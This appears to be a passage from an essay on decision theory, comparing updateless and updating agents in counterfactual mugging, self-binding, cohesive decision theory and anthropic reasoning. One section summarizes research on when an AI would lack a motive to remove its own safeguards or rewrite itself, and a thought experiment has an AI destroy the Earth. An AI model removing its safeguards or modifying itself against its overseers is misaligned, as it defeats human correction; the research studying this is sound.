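Demski's main reply, in the same comment, is that a decision problem should come with some predictable way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. He wants to judge agents by how they deal with the whole construction. Bomb begins with the bomb already in the box, but the predictor and her error rate imply that things could have gone differently, so he argues that an evaluation may count those other outcomes.

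Demski has since worked this idea out in more detail. He defines a decision-point as what an agent believes and wants at one moment, together with the actions open to it. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns an action. He defines a decision problem as a process, possibly involving chance, that takes in a decision procedure and produces a world. The process can run the procedure on several decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but has no access to its code. Philosophers often treat a single decision-point as the whole problem, as if they were advising someone who had just walked in.

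This lets one check whether an agent fits a problem. In the standard Smoking Lesion example, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, but a CDT agent who enjoys smoking should smoke. However, if everyone followed CDT and had the same tastes, they would all smoke, with or without the lesion, and smoking would no longer be a sign of it. An agent that knows it follows CDT therefore can't believe that the statistics apply to people like itself. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent false beliefs about its situation and then penalize it for its choice.

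(The philosopher David Lewis took the opposite view of self-knowledge. He thought we could still ask what would be rational for a partly rational person who lacked it. That makes sense for someone giving advice, but less so for someone designing an agent, who has no reason to build in the defect.)

Demski offers two ways to make the requirement exact. They give different results in the mugging.

The first condition is observation calibration. Each time the agent is consulted, it receives an observation, and its probabilities must equal the true probabilities given that observation. In the mugging, the agent receives the observation "tails" whichever way the coin lands, since Omega needs its answer to that observation after heads too. The agent is certain of tails both times, which meets the condition because the probability of tails given tails is 1. The condition doesn't require the observation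 to be true when Omega is only considering a hypothetical. Any decision procedure can therefore enter the problem, and the ones that pay do better on average, which favours UDT.

The second is subjective-state calibration, which measures how often a particular set of beliefs is right across all the occasions on which the agent holds it, including those inside Omega's hypotheticals. The state "certain that the coin landed tails" occurs in every run of the mugging, but the coin lands heads in half of them, so the certainty fails the test. To fix this, Omega must consider only agents who know they might be hypothetical. Such an agent starts from "the coin appears to have landed tails" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to being inside Omega's prediction. If it counts money paid to the real agent as its own gain, paying is again worth $4,950, so an updating agent pays too.

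Demski prefers the first condition because, unlike the second, it allows predictors to consider observations that never occur. The second also requires a view about how someone should reason when several copies of them may exist. If Omega imagines the agent for no purpose, the second condition can change what the agent should believe, while the first need not. But he says he could come to think the two conditions are equally general.

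Demski argues that if one accepts observation calibration and judges procedures by their average results, the two sides are answering the same question, and paying is better. But someone who agrees with MacAskill can accept calibration, which only rules out unfair tests, and reject average results as the standard. They can grant that Omega's game is a fair test and that payers do better in it on average, and still hold that this average only compares procedures and does not settle what someone who has seen tails should do.

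Demski has another argument that addresses this more directly. He thinks of an agent as many decisions that serve a shared purpose, as the parts of an animal's body do, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. On MacAskill's view, the agent before the toss would pay to stop its later self from keeping the $100, and the later self would be right to keep it. This is an uncomfortable result for one agent with one set of aims, but it isn't a contradiction if the aim was always to do well in whichever world is real. Demski himself allows, in a tentative proposal about moral uncertainty, that an agent may refuse Omega on those grounds.

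He also concedes a difficulty for his own side. An updating agent can work out what to do from its decision-point alone, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, which the problem doesn't supply. Suppose that two agents have just seen tails and are facing Omega. In the first agent's problem, No-mega, a being that rewards refusers, never appears. In the second agent's problem, No-mega appears half the time instead of Omega. Both agents are now certain that they are facing Omega, so an updating agent refuses in both cases. By the prior, being a payer is better in the first problem, while in the second it is worth $2,475 and being a refuser is worth $5,000. The agents can't work out which calculation to use from their current beliefs about which being they face, because those beliefs are the same in both problems.

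UDT defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. Demski thinks this matters little if the agent comes with a prior, as agents in many Bayesian models do. Updating has a real advantage for other agents, because it lets them act without a prior.

### An agent that may be inside the prediction

The second calibration condition suggests another defence of updating. The agent still pays in this defence, because it may be Omega's simulation and the real coin may have landed heads. It can therefore pay without caring about a world it knows isn't real.

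The difficulty is how to count the copies. One test of the idea uses a less generous Omega, who asks for $101 after tails and gives only $100 after heads to those it predicts would pay. After heads, this Omega runs two simulations of the agent seeing tails. An agent that would pay loses an average of $0.50 a game (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 101 = −0.50), so committing to pay would be foolish.

But suppose an agent has just seen tails. On one common way of reasoning, it notices that two of the three possible copies in its position are simulations, so it assigns a probability of 2/3 to being one. If it is a simulation, paying brings the real agent $100. If it is real, paying costs $101. Since 2 × 100 is more than 1 × 101, it pays. An agent that reasons like this will lose about $500 over 1,000 games.

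The agent has counted the second simulation twice. The extra copy raised the agent's probability of being a simulation from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent then credited each copy with the full $100, although the two copies together earn only $100.

| How the agent counts | Value of paying |
| --- | --- |
| By the prior, for the whole game | −$0.50 |
| Probability 2/3 of being simulated, each simulation earns $100 | +$33.00 |
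| Probability 2/3 of being simulated, each simulation earns $50 | −$0.33 |
| Probability 1/2 of being simulated, the simulations together earn $100 | −$0.50 |

The last two rows show two ways for an updating agent to avoid the mistake. The −$0.33 is the same −$0.50 loss divided among an average of one and a half copies per game.

The last row suits EDT. An EDT agent takes its choice as evidence of what all its copies do, so it already counts both simulations when it works out the effect of paying. It can avoid counting them again by keeping the probability of heads at 1/2. DiGiovanni points out that this only works if the copies choose alike and the agent cares equally about what each of them gets. In his example, ten people are in a room. God puts a red jacket on one of them at random after heads, and on all ten after tails. Suppose everyone in red may accept a bet that pays them $5 after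 heads and costs them $1 after tails. Before the toss, accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25 to each person. Someone in red who keeps the probability at 1/2 and counts everybody's money gets 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −$2.50, and refuses. But someone who counts only their own money gets 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = +$2, and accepts a bet that they should have wanted to avoid before the toss.

The third row suits CDT, and it is probably the best answer available to those who favor updating. The agent raises the probability of a world in proportion to the number of observers there who share its evidence, a rule called the self-indication assumption (SIA). It then counts only what its own copy causes. If Omega picks one of the two simulations at random and acts on that simulation's choice, each copy is responsible for $50 on average, and the agent refuses. The rule also works for the selfish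 person in the red jacket, who now thinks tails is ten times as likely as heads, so the bet is worth (1/11) × 5 − (10/11) × 1, or about −$0.45.

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) covers problems in which an agent acts on what it currently observes and remembers nothing of its earlier moves. It proves that if a policy is best by the prior in such a problem, an agent that reasons by CDT and SIA, and expects to follow that policy, has no reason to depart from it. So in these problems an agent can update and still do exactly what an updateless agent would.

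The converse doesn't hold, because the agent may also be content with a worse policy. Suppose that the less generous Omega gives the $100 only if both simulations pay. An agent that expects its copies to refuse has no reason to pay, because its payment alone wouldn't earn the $100. But an agent that expects its copies to pay assigns a 2/3 chance to being a simulation whose refusal would lose the $100, and a 1/3 chance to being the one whose refusal would save $101. It therefore pays, and loses $0.50 per game on average. CDT with SIA allows either policy, and the agent can tell which to choose only by comparing whole policies.

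The same can happen without predictors. A forgetful driver passes two turnings that look alike. Taking the first is worth 1, taking the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. If he expects always to turn off, he concludes that he must be at the first turning. If he drove on, he would turn off at the second and get nothing, so he turns off now and gets 1. His reasoning is correct given what he expects of himself, but he could have had 2 by never turning off.

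DiGiovanni defends updating differently, by accepting some of these losses. His main example is a version of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which scientists wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. With round numbers in place of his symbols, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 after heads and loses $14 after tails. At each waking, she can take another that loses $19 after heads and wins $6 after tails. If she reasons by EDT and SIA, both bets look good. On Sunday, the first is worth $1.50. When she wakes, she gives heads a probability of 1/3 and expects to win twice if the coin landed tails, so the second is worth about $1.67. Yet if she takes every bet, she loses $2 however the coin landed.

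DiGiovanni's Beauty would commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet, if she could. If she can't, he thinks she should take the second when she wakes, because by then she believes that tails is more likely. On Sunday, the certain loss was a reason to reject the combined plan, but she is no longer choosing a plan. He also doesn't think she should give up SIA to avoid the loss. He finds it bizarre for someone's beliefs about the coin to depend on whether they accept CDT or EDT, or on how selfish they are. His position is consistent, but it also commits an agent that reasons by EDT and SIA to paying the less generous Omega, even though each simulation adds nothing to the prize.

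An EDT agent may even respond to copies that play no part in the game. Suppose that Omega predicts perfectly without creating anyone who could wonder whether they are real. The agent's friend Bill decides that if the coin lands heads, he will simulate the agent seeing tails. His simulation has no effect on Omega or on anyone's money. But the agent now thinks that it may be Bill's copy, and if it is, its paying is good evidence that Omega has given the real agent $10,000. So an EDT agent that would have refused may now pay. Bill's simulation doesn't change a CDT agent's decision, because the copy's choice has no effect on the payout.

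The defence also depends on how Omega works and on what a copy wants. A simulation that cared only about its own future would have no reason to earn money for someone outside the simulation. MacAskill also points out that predictors in general needn't run anything like the agent's own reasoning. A predictor might use the person's past behaviour, or their nationality if Scots and English people tended to choose differently. Someone who knew that Omega worked like this could be sure that they were real and that the coin had landed tails. DiGiovanni's argument about what is available would then apply in full, and an updating agent would keep its $100.

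## The case for binding oneself before the evidence arrives

An updating agent that is sure it is real, and sure the coin landed tails, keeps its $100. But if it had heard of the game a day earlier, it would have wanted to make sure that it paid. A third position accepts both judgements. On this view, updating is right, and an updating agent that sees such a problem coming should therefore bind itself. Binding oneself means fixing a later choice in advance, by contract, by firm resolve or by rewriting one's own decision procedure.

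### What it is worth to become a payer

Suppose an agent can spend c dollars to rewrite itself so that it will pay Omega. Before the toss, an agent that will pay expects $4,950 more than one that will refuse, so the rewrite has an expected gain of 4,950 − c dollars. If the agent thinks it will meet Omega only with probability p, the expected gain is 4,950p − c dollars, so a $10 rewrite is worthwhile if p is above about 0.2 percent.

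An ordinary CDT agent can do this calculation. Heads is still possible at that point, and rewriting itself causes Omega to predict that it would pay. After tails, rewriting itself to pay would bring the agent −$100 − c, compared with $0 for leaving itself alone.

*Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory* (Benja, 2010) agrees that someone who hasn't yet seen the evidence should become an updateless agent, or build one, but denies that this makes paying the best choice for someone who has seen tails. In Benja's view, acting on earlier knowledge is only "the best of the bad alternatives", because an agent whose choices at different times conflict does badly.

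Benja illustrates this by adding an entry fee to the mugging. The agent must pay $1 before the toss, and another $100 after tails, to be someone who wins $10,000 after heads. Before the toss the whole deal is worth $4,949, so the agent pays the dollar. After tails it refuses to pay the $100. Omega foresaw this, so the agent has paid $1 for a prize it could never win. (The trap catches only an agent that doesn't foresee its own refusal. A more careful updating agent keeps its dollar if it can't bind itself, and so misses a deal worth $4,949.)

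Partial binding helps too. One reader of Benja's post imagined an agent that can't yet make firm commitments but gradually installs stronger ones. If it raises its chance of paying from 0 to only 20 percent, and Omega's chance of rewarding it rises to match, it gains an average of 0.2 × $4,950 = $990.

### Why the date matters

A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Wednesday gains only if Omega makes its prediction afterward, because the rewrite can't cause a prediction made on Tuesday. The agent must also not know by Wednesday that the coin landed tails. The date of the toss matters less. If Omega tossed the coin on Monday and kept the result secret, the agent still gives heads a weight of 0.5 on Wednesday, and becoming a payer is still worth $4,950 − c.

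If Omega made its prediction on Tuesday, an agent that later binds itself to pay loses $50 on average and gains nothing by it. A CDT agent will therefore write its new procedure so that it refuses to pay whenever the prediction came before the rewrite. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that an EDT agent may decide otherwise, because its decision to rewrite itself is evidence about what sort of agent it was on Tuesday, and so about what Omega predicted. With these payoffs, and ignoring the cost of rewriting, the EDT agent has enough reason to bind itself to pay even when the prediction came first if doing so raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than 1 percentage point.

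Decision theorists call the agent that an X agent would turn itself into "Son of X". Son of CDT doesn't need a separate rule for each problem it might face. It can commit in general to doing whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do when it was rewritten, if it had known about the problem then. A CDT agent that made this commitment last year will pay Omega today, even if it had never heard of counterfactual mugging, as long as Omega made its prediction after the commitment.

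The table compares four agents, all playing a game in which Omega makes its prediction after the toss. The updating agents follow CDT, and the later game has a new coin and a new prediction.

| Agent | Pays after tails in this game | Pays after tails in a later game | Value of this game before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updateless from the start | Yes | Yes | $4,950 |
| Updating, never bound | No | No | $0 |
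| Updating, bound before the toss | Yes | Yes | $4,950 − c |
| Updating, bound after seeing tails | No | Yes | $0 |

The last agent may still have a good reason to rewrite itself, but only to do better in later games. The rewrite would not change its refusal to pay in the present one.

Benja's main example puts all of humanity in this agent's position. Omega announces that it made a decision a million years ago based on a distant digit of pi that nobody can calculate. If the digit was even, Omega destroyed the Earth unless it predicted that a certain AI would one day press a button. If it did predict this, it spared the Earth and turned the star Alpha Centauri purple. If the digit was odd, Omega did nothing, but pressing the button now will destroy the Earth.

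Someone choosing a million years ago, with no evidence about the digit, would want the AI to press the button. The Earth has a 50% chance of lasting whether or not the AI presses, but if the AI presses, the Earth gets an extra million years in the cases where it doesn't last. Anyone who can see that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, however, can infer that the digit is odd and that pressing will certainly destroy the Earth. Everyone alive has always had this evidence, so no one has ever had a reason to bind themselves to press. Benja therefore concludes that people today should build an AI that doesn't press the button. Anyone building the AI before this evidence was available should have made one that presses, even though it would know it was destroying humanity.

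Benja later gave up this verdict. A person in a world that Omega never allowed to exist would also reason "I exist, so the digit must be odd". If Omega can work out what that person would decide and acts on it in the real world, this reasoning can do harm there. That reply takes Benja back towards UDT, because it implies that people should choose as if they didn't know whether the digit was odd or even.

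### What the successor keeps

An agent that rewrites itself keeps the weights it has at that moment, which reflect what it has already learned and will not change with what it learns later. Suppose one CDT agent rewrites itself on Monday and another on Wednesday, and both see a coin land tails on Tuesday. On Thursday Omega predicts how each would respond, and on Friday it asks each for $100 because the coin landed tails. The first agent pays and the second refuses. An agent that had been updateless since before the toss would pay regardless of when it rewrote itself.

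This gives Son of CDT a definite prior, the beliefs it held on the day it changed, whereas the choice of prior is an awkward question for UDT. But that day may be an accident. Our two agents had the same evidence and aims by Wednesday evening, but they will always disagree about Tuesday's coin.

An agent that binds itself may need to fix its values in advance, along with its prior weights. Dai gives the example of a person about to be copied, whose copies may each care only about themselves. In a comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he considers whether people should "freeze" their selfish values, becoming updateless from the prior they hold at that time and changing their values to fit. They could also rewind their values to an earlier state or keep a decision theory that looks irrational, and he doesn't know which to choose. Binding before the copying would make the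 two copies cooperate, but only by making each care about something it otherwise wouldn't.

Son of CDT is also a rather indirect theory of rational choice. To find out what it would do, one has to work out which agent CDT would have chosen to become, and then what that agent would do. Anyone with an independent reason to like the resulting agent would presumably describe it directly instead of deriving it from CDT. These objections matter less when deciding what to build, because someone who generally trusts an agent's decisions has no special reason to distrust its decision to replace itself.

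A more practical worry is that early binding can become a race. Two agents that expect to threaten or bargain with each other may each want to commit first, so that the other has to take the commitment as given. The earlier they commit, the less they have thought about what they are committing to, and a rewritten agent keeps acting on the weights it had when it committed.

### Whether being unable to bind oneself is a defect

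Not everyone can rewrite themselves, and many people can't keep a resolution to get up early. If an updating agent loses money only because it can't bind itself, is its decision theory at fault?

Philosophers were arguing about this before Nesov described the mugging. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units of utility.

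Taking the first piece leaves Eve better off by 1/2 whatever else she does, because one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. The same reasoning applies to every later piece. So she takes them all, gains 1, loses 10 and ends up at −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could bind herself, she might take the first hundred pieces and stop, which would give her nearly the whole apple and let her stay in Eden.

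Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame decision theory for Eve's fate. They argue that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and that lacking this ability is not a deficiency. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) generalizes this into the Binding Principle, under which counterintuitive results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. In the mugging, this principle would excuse an updating agent that first hears of the game after tails, since it would have had an expected gain of $4,950 if it could have bound itself beforehand.

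The principle also affects the older dispute between EDT and CDT. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a first box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take a second box too. The second box always holds $1,000. EDT agents take one box and usually leave with $1 million, while CDT agents take both and usually leave with $1,000. A defender of CDT can answer that EDT agents sometimes end up poorer than they need to be. Meacham gives two cases, and in both the EDT agent loses because it learned something before choosing.

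In the first case, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An EDT agent takes both, so the predictor normally leaves the first box empty and the agent gets $1,000. Someone who would take only the first box whatever they saw would normally get $1 million. In the second case, from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. The EDT agent backs the Red Sox whatever the prediction, because that bet pays more if it wins and loses less if it doesn't. It loses about $7 over the series, while a CDT agent ignores the prediction, backs the Yankees and gains about $7.

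The Binding Principle was meant to protect ordinary decision theory in general, but it protects EDT better than CDT. An EDT agent that could bind itself would avoid both losses by settling its choices before it learned anything, so by the principle neither case counts against EDT. A CDT agent that could bind itself would still take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, because the agent can't cause a prediction made that early. The same goes for a mugging in which Omega made its prediction before the agent existed.

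Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has more options than one that can't, and so faces a different decision problem. Doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly when binding is impossible. He compares the appeal to binding with an old defence of CDT. Death, who is excellent at predicting people, waits for a man in either Damascus or Aleppo. Under CDT, as soon as the man settles on one city, he has a reason to prefer the other. Some philosophers replied that this instability disappears if the man can let a random device choose for him. But that helps only if Death can't predict the device, which changes the problem by raising the man's chance of living from almost none to 50 percent. A decision theory still has to apply to people without such a device, however useful one would be, just as it has to apply to people who don't know everything.

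Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a decision rule isn't at fault for a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding. This doesn't help standard decision theory, because he can state a rule that avoids these results without binding.

### Meacham's rule and UDT

The rule tells the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. Meacham called it committal decision theory in this draft, and it is now better known as cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The agent scores each strategy as follows:

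CoEU(CS) = the sum, over all worlds w, of ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to world w, and ic(w : CS) is its initial credence in w, supposing it follows CS. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what that strategy prescribes for its present situation. It can do this without willpower or any earlier plan or promise.

If the agent initially gave heads a credence of 0.5, the strategy of paying Omega has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing, so the agent pays after tails. This goes beyond the case for binding, which gives an agent no reason to pay if it first hears of the game after losing.

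Meacham finished the draft in May 2009, three months before Dai published his design, and his formula is nearly the same as the one in UDT 1.1. In both, the agent chooses a whole policy using weights that its evidence doesn't change, but Meacham's weights are credences, while Dai's are part of the utility function. Meacham's formula also has an evidential version and a causal one, depending on how one reads the supposition. On the causal reading, following a strategy can't affect a prediction made before the agent existed. UDT, by contrast, counts Omega's computation as a consequence of the agent's output, however long ago Omega ran it.

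He is undecided whether "initial" credences are the agent's actual first credences, those it ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal subject in its situation. He also offers a variant for agents that don't know their first credences. Such an agent uses its present utilities and averages over the initial credences it now thinks it may have had. In the mugging, a person who thinks they probably began with even odds would still pay.

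The rule also has odd results, some of which Meacham lists. An agent following its evidential version takes only the first of two transparent boxes, even though she can see the extra $1,000. The rule also implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar should go there, even though she expects to start drinking if she does. This is because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the rule evaluates that strategy as if she would follow it to the end. That makes the rule risky as practical advice, because people are often bad at carrying out the second half of a plan.

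### Agents that would leave themselves alone

If updating agents want to rewrite themselves, the next question is which agents don't. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) claims that on a large class of problems, both CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate the kind of agent he proposes, if given the option. His theory treats the decision-maker as a computation whose result can appear in several places, including inside a predictor. The claim leaves open whether his kind of agent would also want to rewrite itself.

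Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove some results about this second question for UDT, though they describe their proofs as mathematical sketches. They want to know when an AI would have no motive to remove its own safeguards. They say an agent at one moment trusts the agent at another if, given the opportunity, the first doesn't prefer to modify the second.

The first theorem covers UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that for every act of self-modification, the agent could also perform an outwardly identical act that changes nothing. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. The theorem also assumes Policy Fairness, which says that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Suppose one policy has the agent rewrite itself before the toss and then pay after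 tails. Under another policy, the agent only pretends to rewrite itself, and still pays after tails. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

This argument doesn't carry over to an updating agent. It can go through the same steps before the toss, but when it sees tails it will choose again using its new weights and refuse to pay. To bind itself, it has to physically modify itself before the toss.

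Demski and colleagues don't find the first theorem very satisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent works out all its choices in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. Realistic agents have to do some of their thinking later. UDT 1.0, which considers one observation at a time, is closer to this, but it can get stuck when its separate choices need to match, which gives it a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action. Given this and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 has no strict preference for modifying itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions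 are good.

In the third theorem the agent knows only that its later choices will come from the UDT 1.0 rule, and not what they will be. The price is a longer list of assumptions:

- each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and can't force further modifications;
- forcing a later action has the same expected utility as pretending to force it and taking that action anyway;
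- the agent expects its later choice to remain the best one when it is combined with the best unmodified choice now;
- it values "whatever my rule picks as part of the best pair of actions" at least as highly as that best pair itself.

The last of these assumptions is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They expect that the limit on modifications can be relaxed. But the proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations without contradiction, which is difficult for any agent with limited computing power.

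All three theorems measure expected utility by the agent's prior. They support the idea that an agent needs to bind itself only once. Son of CDT resembles an updateless agent from the day of the rewrite, though the theorems cover only UDT. The theorems can't establish that someone who has just seen tails should return to their earlier weights.

### Loyalty to an earlier self

A recent proposal is meant to keep UDT's recommendations without calling them rational in the usual sense. In this proposal, decision theory covers which choice is best now, and a separate theory of commitment covers how agents should hold their future selves to choices that will look irrational when the time comes. If someone has resolved to act as they would earlier have wanted to bind themselves to act, they pay Omega as a way of cooperating with their past self. They needn't believe that heads worlds are real, or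 that paying changes what happened there.

This fairly describes how some people might come to pay. People do sometimes get out of bed early only because they told themselves to the night before. But paying after tails is less like cooperation than like keeping a promise to someone who can no longer do anything for you. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation benefits both players, whereas the person who pays after tails gets nothing back from the one who made the resolution.

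A person who never made the resolution has no promise to keep, so the proposal is to make it now. The reasoning is that it must be good to commit to whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. This principle can fail for a CDT agent, which benefits from committing today to pay on future predictions but would waste money by committing to pay on past ones. In practice the difference may be small, because hardly anyone has had their choices predicted in enough detail to matter.

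Loyalty's role at the moment of choice is also unclear. If it leaves the person unable to refuse, they are bound in the ordinary way. If it is one consideration among others, the person is an updating agent who values loyalty, much like Schwarz's proud blackmail victim. Omega will take into account how much they value it. Someone whose loyalty is worth $50 to them will refuse to pay $100, so they would have won nothing if the coin had landed heads.

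### Acting as if bound

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues that wanting to have bound yourself earlier gives you no reason to pay now if you never did so. He separates the earlier self, "0-you", from the later one, "1-you". In Newcomb's problem, 0-you benefits if the predictor expects 1-you to take one box, but 1-you gains nothing by taking only one. He sees no independent reason to judge what 1-you does by how well anyone other than 1-you fares.

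One might answer that acting rationally always involves following through on intentions, since some time always passes between deciding and acting. DiGiovanni replies that, in the vast majority of cases, either nothing relevant has changed in the meantime or the intention itself determines what happens, so the later self has nothing left to decide. The unbound agent in the mugging, by contrast, has learned that the coin landed tails and is still free to refuse.

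It can also be rational to make oneself do something foolish. If a billionaire offered $1 million to anyone who rewrote themselves to burn $100 every New Year's Day, most people should accept, but the offer wouldn't make burning the money any more sensible. A person who kept the million and escaped the rewriting would have no reason to burn anything.

Meacham anticipates the core of this objection, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that this depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximizing expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes the theory he disputes. If it means following his rule, an agent that pays is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. So the objection can't refute the rule without assuming what Meacham disputes. But this reply gives an updating agent no reason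 to adopt the rule. For that, Meacham relies on the rule giving more intuitive advice in cases like Satan's Apple. DiGiovanni doesn't accept arguments that start from verdicts about what to choose, and someone who has seen tails and has no intuition that they should pay is unlikely to find Meacham's argument persuasive.

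## Whether the caring reading itself changes the choice

An agent that follows Meacham's rule pays Omega the $100, and so does one built to Dai's design, although Meacham's weights are credences and Dai's are part of what the agent wants. DiGiovanni, like Meacham, takes probabilities to be beliefs, but he would keep the money. This suggests that the choice between belief and concern may not do much by itself to determine whether an agent pays.

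### Rescaling weights and utilities

We calculate a policy's expected utility by multiplying each world's weight by the policy's utility in that world and adding the products. If we multiply any world's weight by a positive number c and divide all the agent's utilities in that world by c, the products stay the same, so every policy keeps its expected utility and its rank.

In the mugging, let c be 1.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails. The weights change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. The $10,000 prize now has a utility of about 5,556, and losing $100 has a utility of −500.

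| | Heads: weight × utility | Tails: weight × utility | Paying, before the toss | Paying, after updating on tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 0.5 × 10,000 | 0.5 × −100 | +4,950 | −100 |
| Rescaled agent | 0.9 × 5,556 | 0.1 × −500 | +4,950 | −500 |

Refusing is worth 0 throughout. Both agents want to be payers before the toss, and if they update, both refuse after tails.

The same holds when the evidence leaves several worlds standing. Updating deletes the same terms from both sums and leaves the same products in place. Each agent then divides by its total remaining weight. The two agents have different totals, but each uses a single total for all its policies, so dividing by it can't reorder them. (This assumes that the evidence excludes the same worlds whichever policy the agent follows. An odd case below breaks that assumption.)

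This calculation doesn't depend on what the weights stand for. If a believer and a carer start with the same products and treat excluded worlds in the same way, they make the same choices. In the mugging, keeping the heads term changes the choice from refusing to paying, whether the agent reads the 0.5 as a probability or as a measure of concern.

Belief and concern are different states of mind, even when they lead to the same choice. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home may think rain is unlikely, or may not mind getting wet. Decision theorists have long known that choices alone don't separate the two. The usual foundation for expected utility is a representation theorem, which starts from an agent's preferences among acts. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, they can be represented by a probability function and a utility function, so that the agent always prefers the act with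 the higher expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that on the standard interpretation both functions are only mathematical constructs built from the preferences. The theorem doesn't show that the constructed probability matches how strongly the agent believes anything.

Suppose an updateless agent has just seen tails, and a bookmaker who makes no predictions offers it a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Accepting would lose it $1 in the tails world and change nothing in the heads world, where the agent never faces this choice. So it declines, just as if it gave heads a probability of zero. A minute later it pays Omega, which makes sense only if it gives heads a weight above 1/101. Its responses to the bookmaker and to Omega therefore imply different probabilities of heads.

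Ordinary bets can mislead in a similar way, because they mix how likely an outcome is with how much the winnings would be worth if it happened. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi gives the example of betting on hyperinflation. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting $1 if there is no hyperinflation and $10 if there is. If a dollar were worth the same either way, their probability of hyperinflation would be 1/11. If hyperinflation left a dollar worth a tenth as much, their probability would be 1/2.

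Matolcsi replaces money with pleasant experiences and finds that Sleeping Beauty's odds then depend on her values. Each time she wakes (once after heads, twice after tails), she can choose to get a piece of chocolate either if the coin landed heads or if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If eating two identical chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If it is no better than eating one, she is indifferent at about p = 0.382, though her opinion of the coin can be the same in both cases.

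Easwaran would prefer to start from degrees of belief and utilities and use them to determine which preferences an agent ought to have, though he doesn't claim to have a sufficient argument for abandoning the standard view. He draws on philosophers who think that the fundamental aim of belief is truth. If they are right, the two kinds of weight are open to different criticisms. Someone who has seen the coin land tails and still believes to degree 0.5 that it landed heads is further from the truth than they need to be. That criticism doesn't apply to someone who cares to degree 0.5 about what would have happened after heads. The difference affects whether their attitude is defensible, but not what they choose.

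### Four kinds of agent

Since the reading of the weights and the treatment of excluded worlds are separate matters, there are four ways to combine them.

| | Keeps the heads term after tails | Drops the heads term after tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights are beliefs | Follows Meacham's rule, and pays | Updates in the ordinary way, and refuses |
| Weights are concern | Follows Dai's design, and pays | Cares only about worlds that fit what it has seen, and refuses |

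A believer can keep the term for heads without thinking that heads might still have happened, but it must explain why its initial credences should still guide it. A carer has a simpler explanation for keeping the term, which is that the heads world still matters to it.

An agent that treats probability as a weight of concern can also drop the term. Benja Fallenstein, the Benja of the purple-star example, worked out a theory for such an agent and called it pseudo-Bayesian decision theory. The agent doesn't care what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer facing the present choice, although updating doesn't rule any world out.

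To compare this with ordinary updating, let P(w) be the prior weight of world w, and u(w, π) the utility of that world if the agent follows policy π. Let m(w, π) be 1 if the agent exists in w as a conscious observer with its present evidence, and 0 if it doesn't. The pseudo-Bayesian agent picks the policy with the highest value of

V(π) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × m(w, π) × u(w, π)

An agent that updates divides the same sum by the total weight of the worlds where it exists, which is the sum of P(w) × m(w, π). If its existence in each world doesn't depend on its policy, this total is the same for every policy, so the two agents always make the same choice.

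In the mugging, the person who sees tails exists only in the tails world, if Omega can make its prediction without creating a conscious copy of them. The pseudo-Bayesian agent values paying at −$50 and the updating agent values it at −$100, so both refuse.

### The button

Benja doesn't recommend pseudo-Bayesian theory. It was meant to give updating its best chance in cases where an agent's choice affects whether the agent exists, and Benja thinks it fails there too.

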